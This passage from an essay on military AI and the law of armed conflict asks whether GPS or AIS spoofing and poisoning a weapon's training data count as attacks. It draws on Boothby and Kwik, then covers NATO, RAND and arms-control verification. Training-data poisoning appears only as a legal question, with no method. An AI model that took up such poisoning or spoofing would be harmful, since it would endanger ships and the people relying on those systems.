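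William Boothby, a lawyer who contributed to the *Tallinn Manual*, distinguishes seizing a weapon from parrying it. Someone who parries diverts the violence from its intended target without choosing a new one and, in Boothby's view, does not become an attacker. Kwik mentions, in another context, that British intelligence in the Second World War fed Germany false reports that led its bombers to hit civilian neighbourhoods. This would probably be a parry under Boothby's reasoning but an attack under Kwik's test, if the test were extended from AI to human bomber crews and the British could foresee where the bombs would fall.

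### False civilian signals

This reasoning applies to some false AIS and GPS signals, although Kwik's article is about misled weapons. If the boat's owners broadcast false positions for their own warships during a war, that would look like an ordinary ruse. If a warship broadcast the identity of a hospital ship so that it could approach and fire, that would look like perfidy. Disguise as a merchant ship is less clear, because naval law has traditionally allowed warships to fly false flags until they attack.

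The *Tallinn Manual* defines an attack only by foreseeable injury or damage, so a false GPS signal that puts a ferry on the rocks can qualify even though no weapon is involved. Spoofing GPS in a crowded strait at night might therefore be an attack on the ships there. Brief jamming that makes crews switch to radar probably would not be, though the duty of constant care would still apply.

Kwik discusses someone who poisons a weapon's training data a month before the enemy decides where to use the weapon. He doubts that the poisoner can foresee the harm well enough for the act to count as an attack. An invented voyage in a public archive is further from any harm, and if the false track entered a training set years later, it would be even harder to connect to its maker.

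Most probing would happen before any war, when these rules do not apply. In peacetime, other rules, including the constitution of the UN telecommunications agency, govern interference with radio signals. The Atlantic Council leaves open whether NATO should treat poisoning an adversary's data as an offensive cyber operation.

### Agreements and communication channels

RAND recommends that governments share information about incidents with allies, review serious ones afterwards, and set up communication channels with competitors and adversaries. The Atlantic Council wants allies to agree in advance on what would trigger a response and who may order it. Advance authority prevents indecision but leaves operators less time to discover a fault. The Council also advises NATO not to shift its red lines when an adversary claims that an AI-enabled attack was an accident. Keeping them fixed denies the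 adversary an easy excuse but risks punishing a real accident.

Limits on military AI would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz compare them with a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for a neural network, and methods for studying its internal workings are not yet good enough to convince all experts. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

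Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest that confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation, may be more realistic for now than formal limits. In the strait, the two countries could announce tests of uncrewed vessels in advance and keep a telephone line open between their naval headquarters.

A phone call would help most if each side could believe the other. The drone's owners would deny an attack whether or not they had made one. The boat's owners could hand over its logs to support a claim that it had malfunctioned, but the drone's owners would then learn what the boat perceived and how it chose its course.
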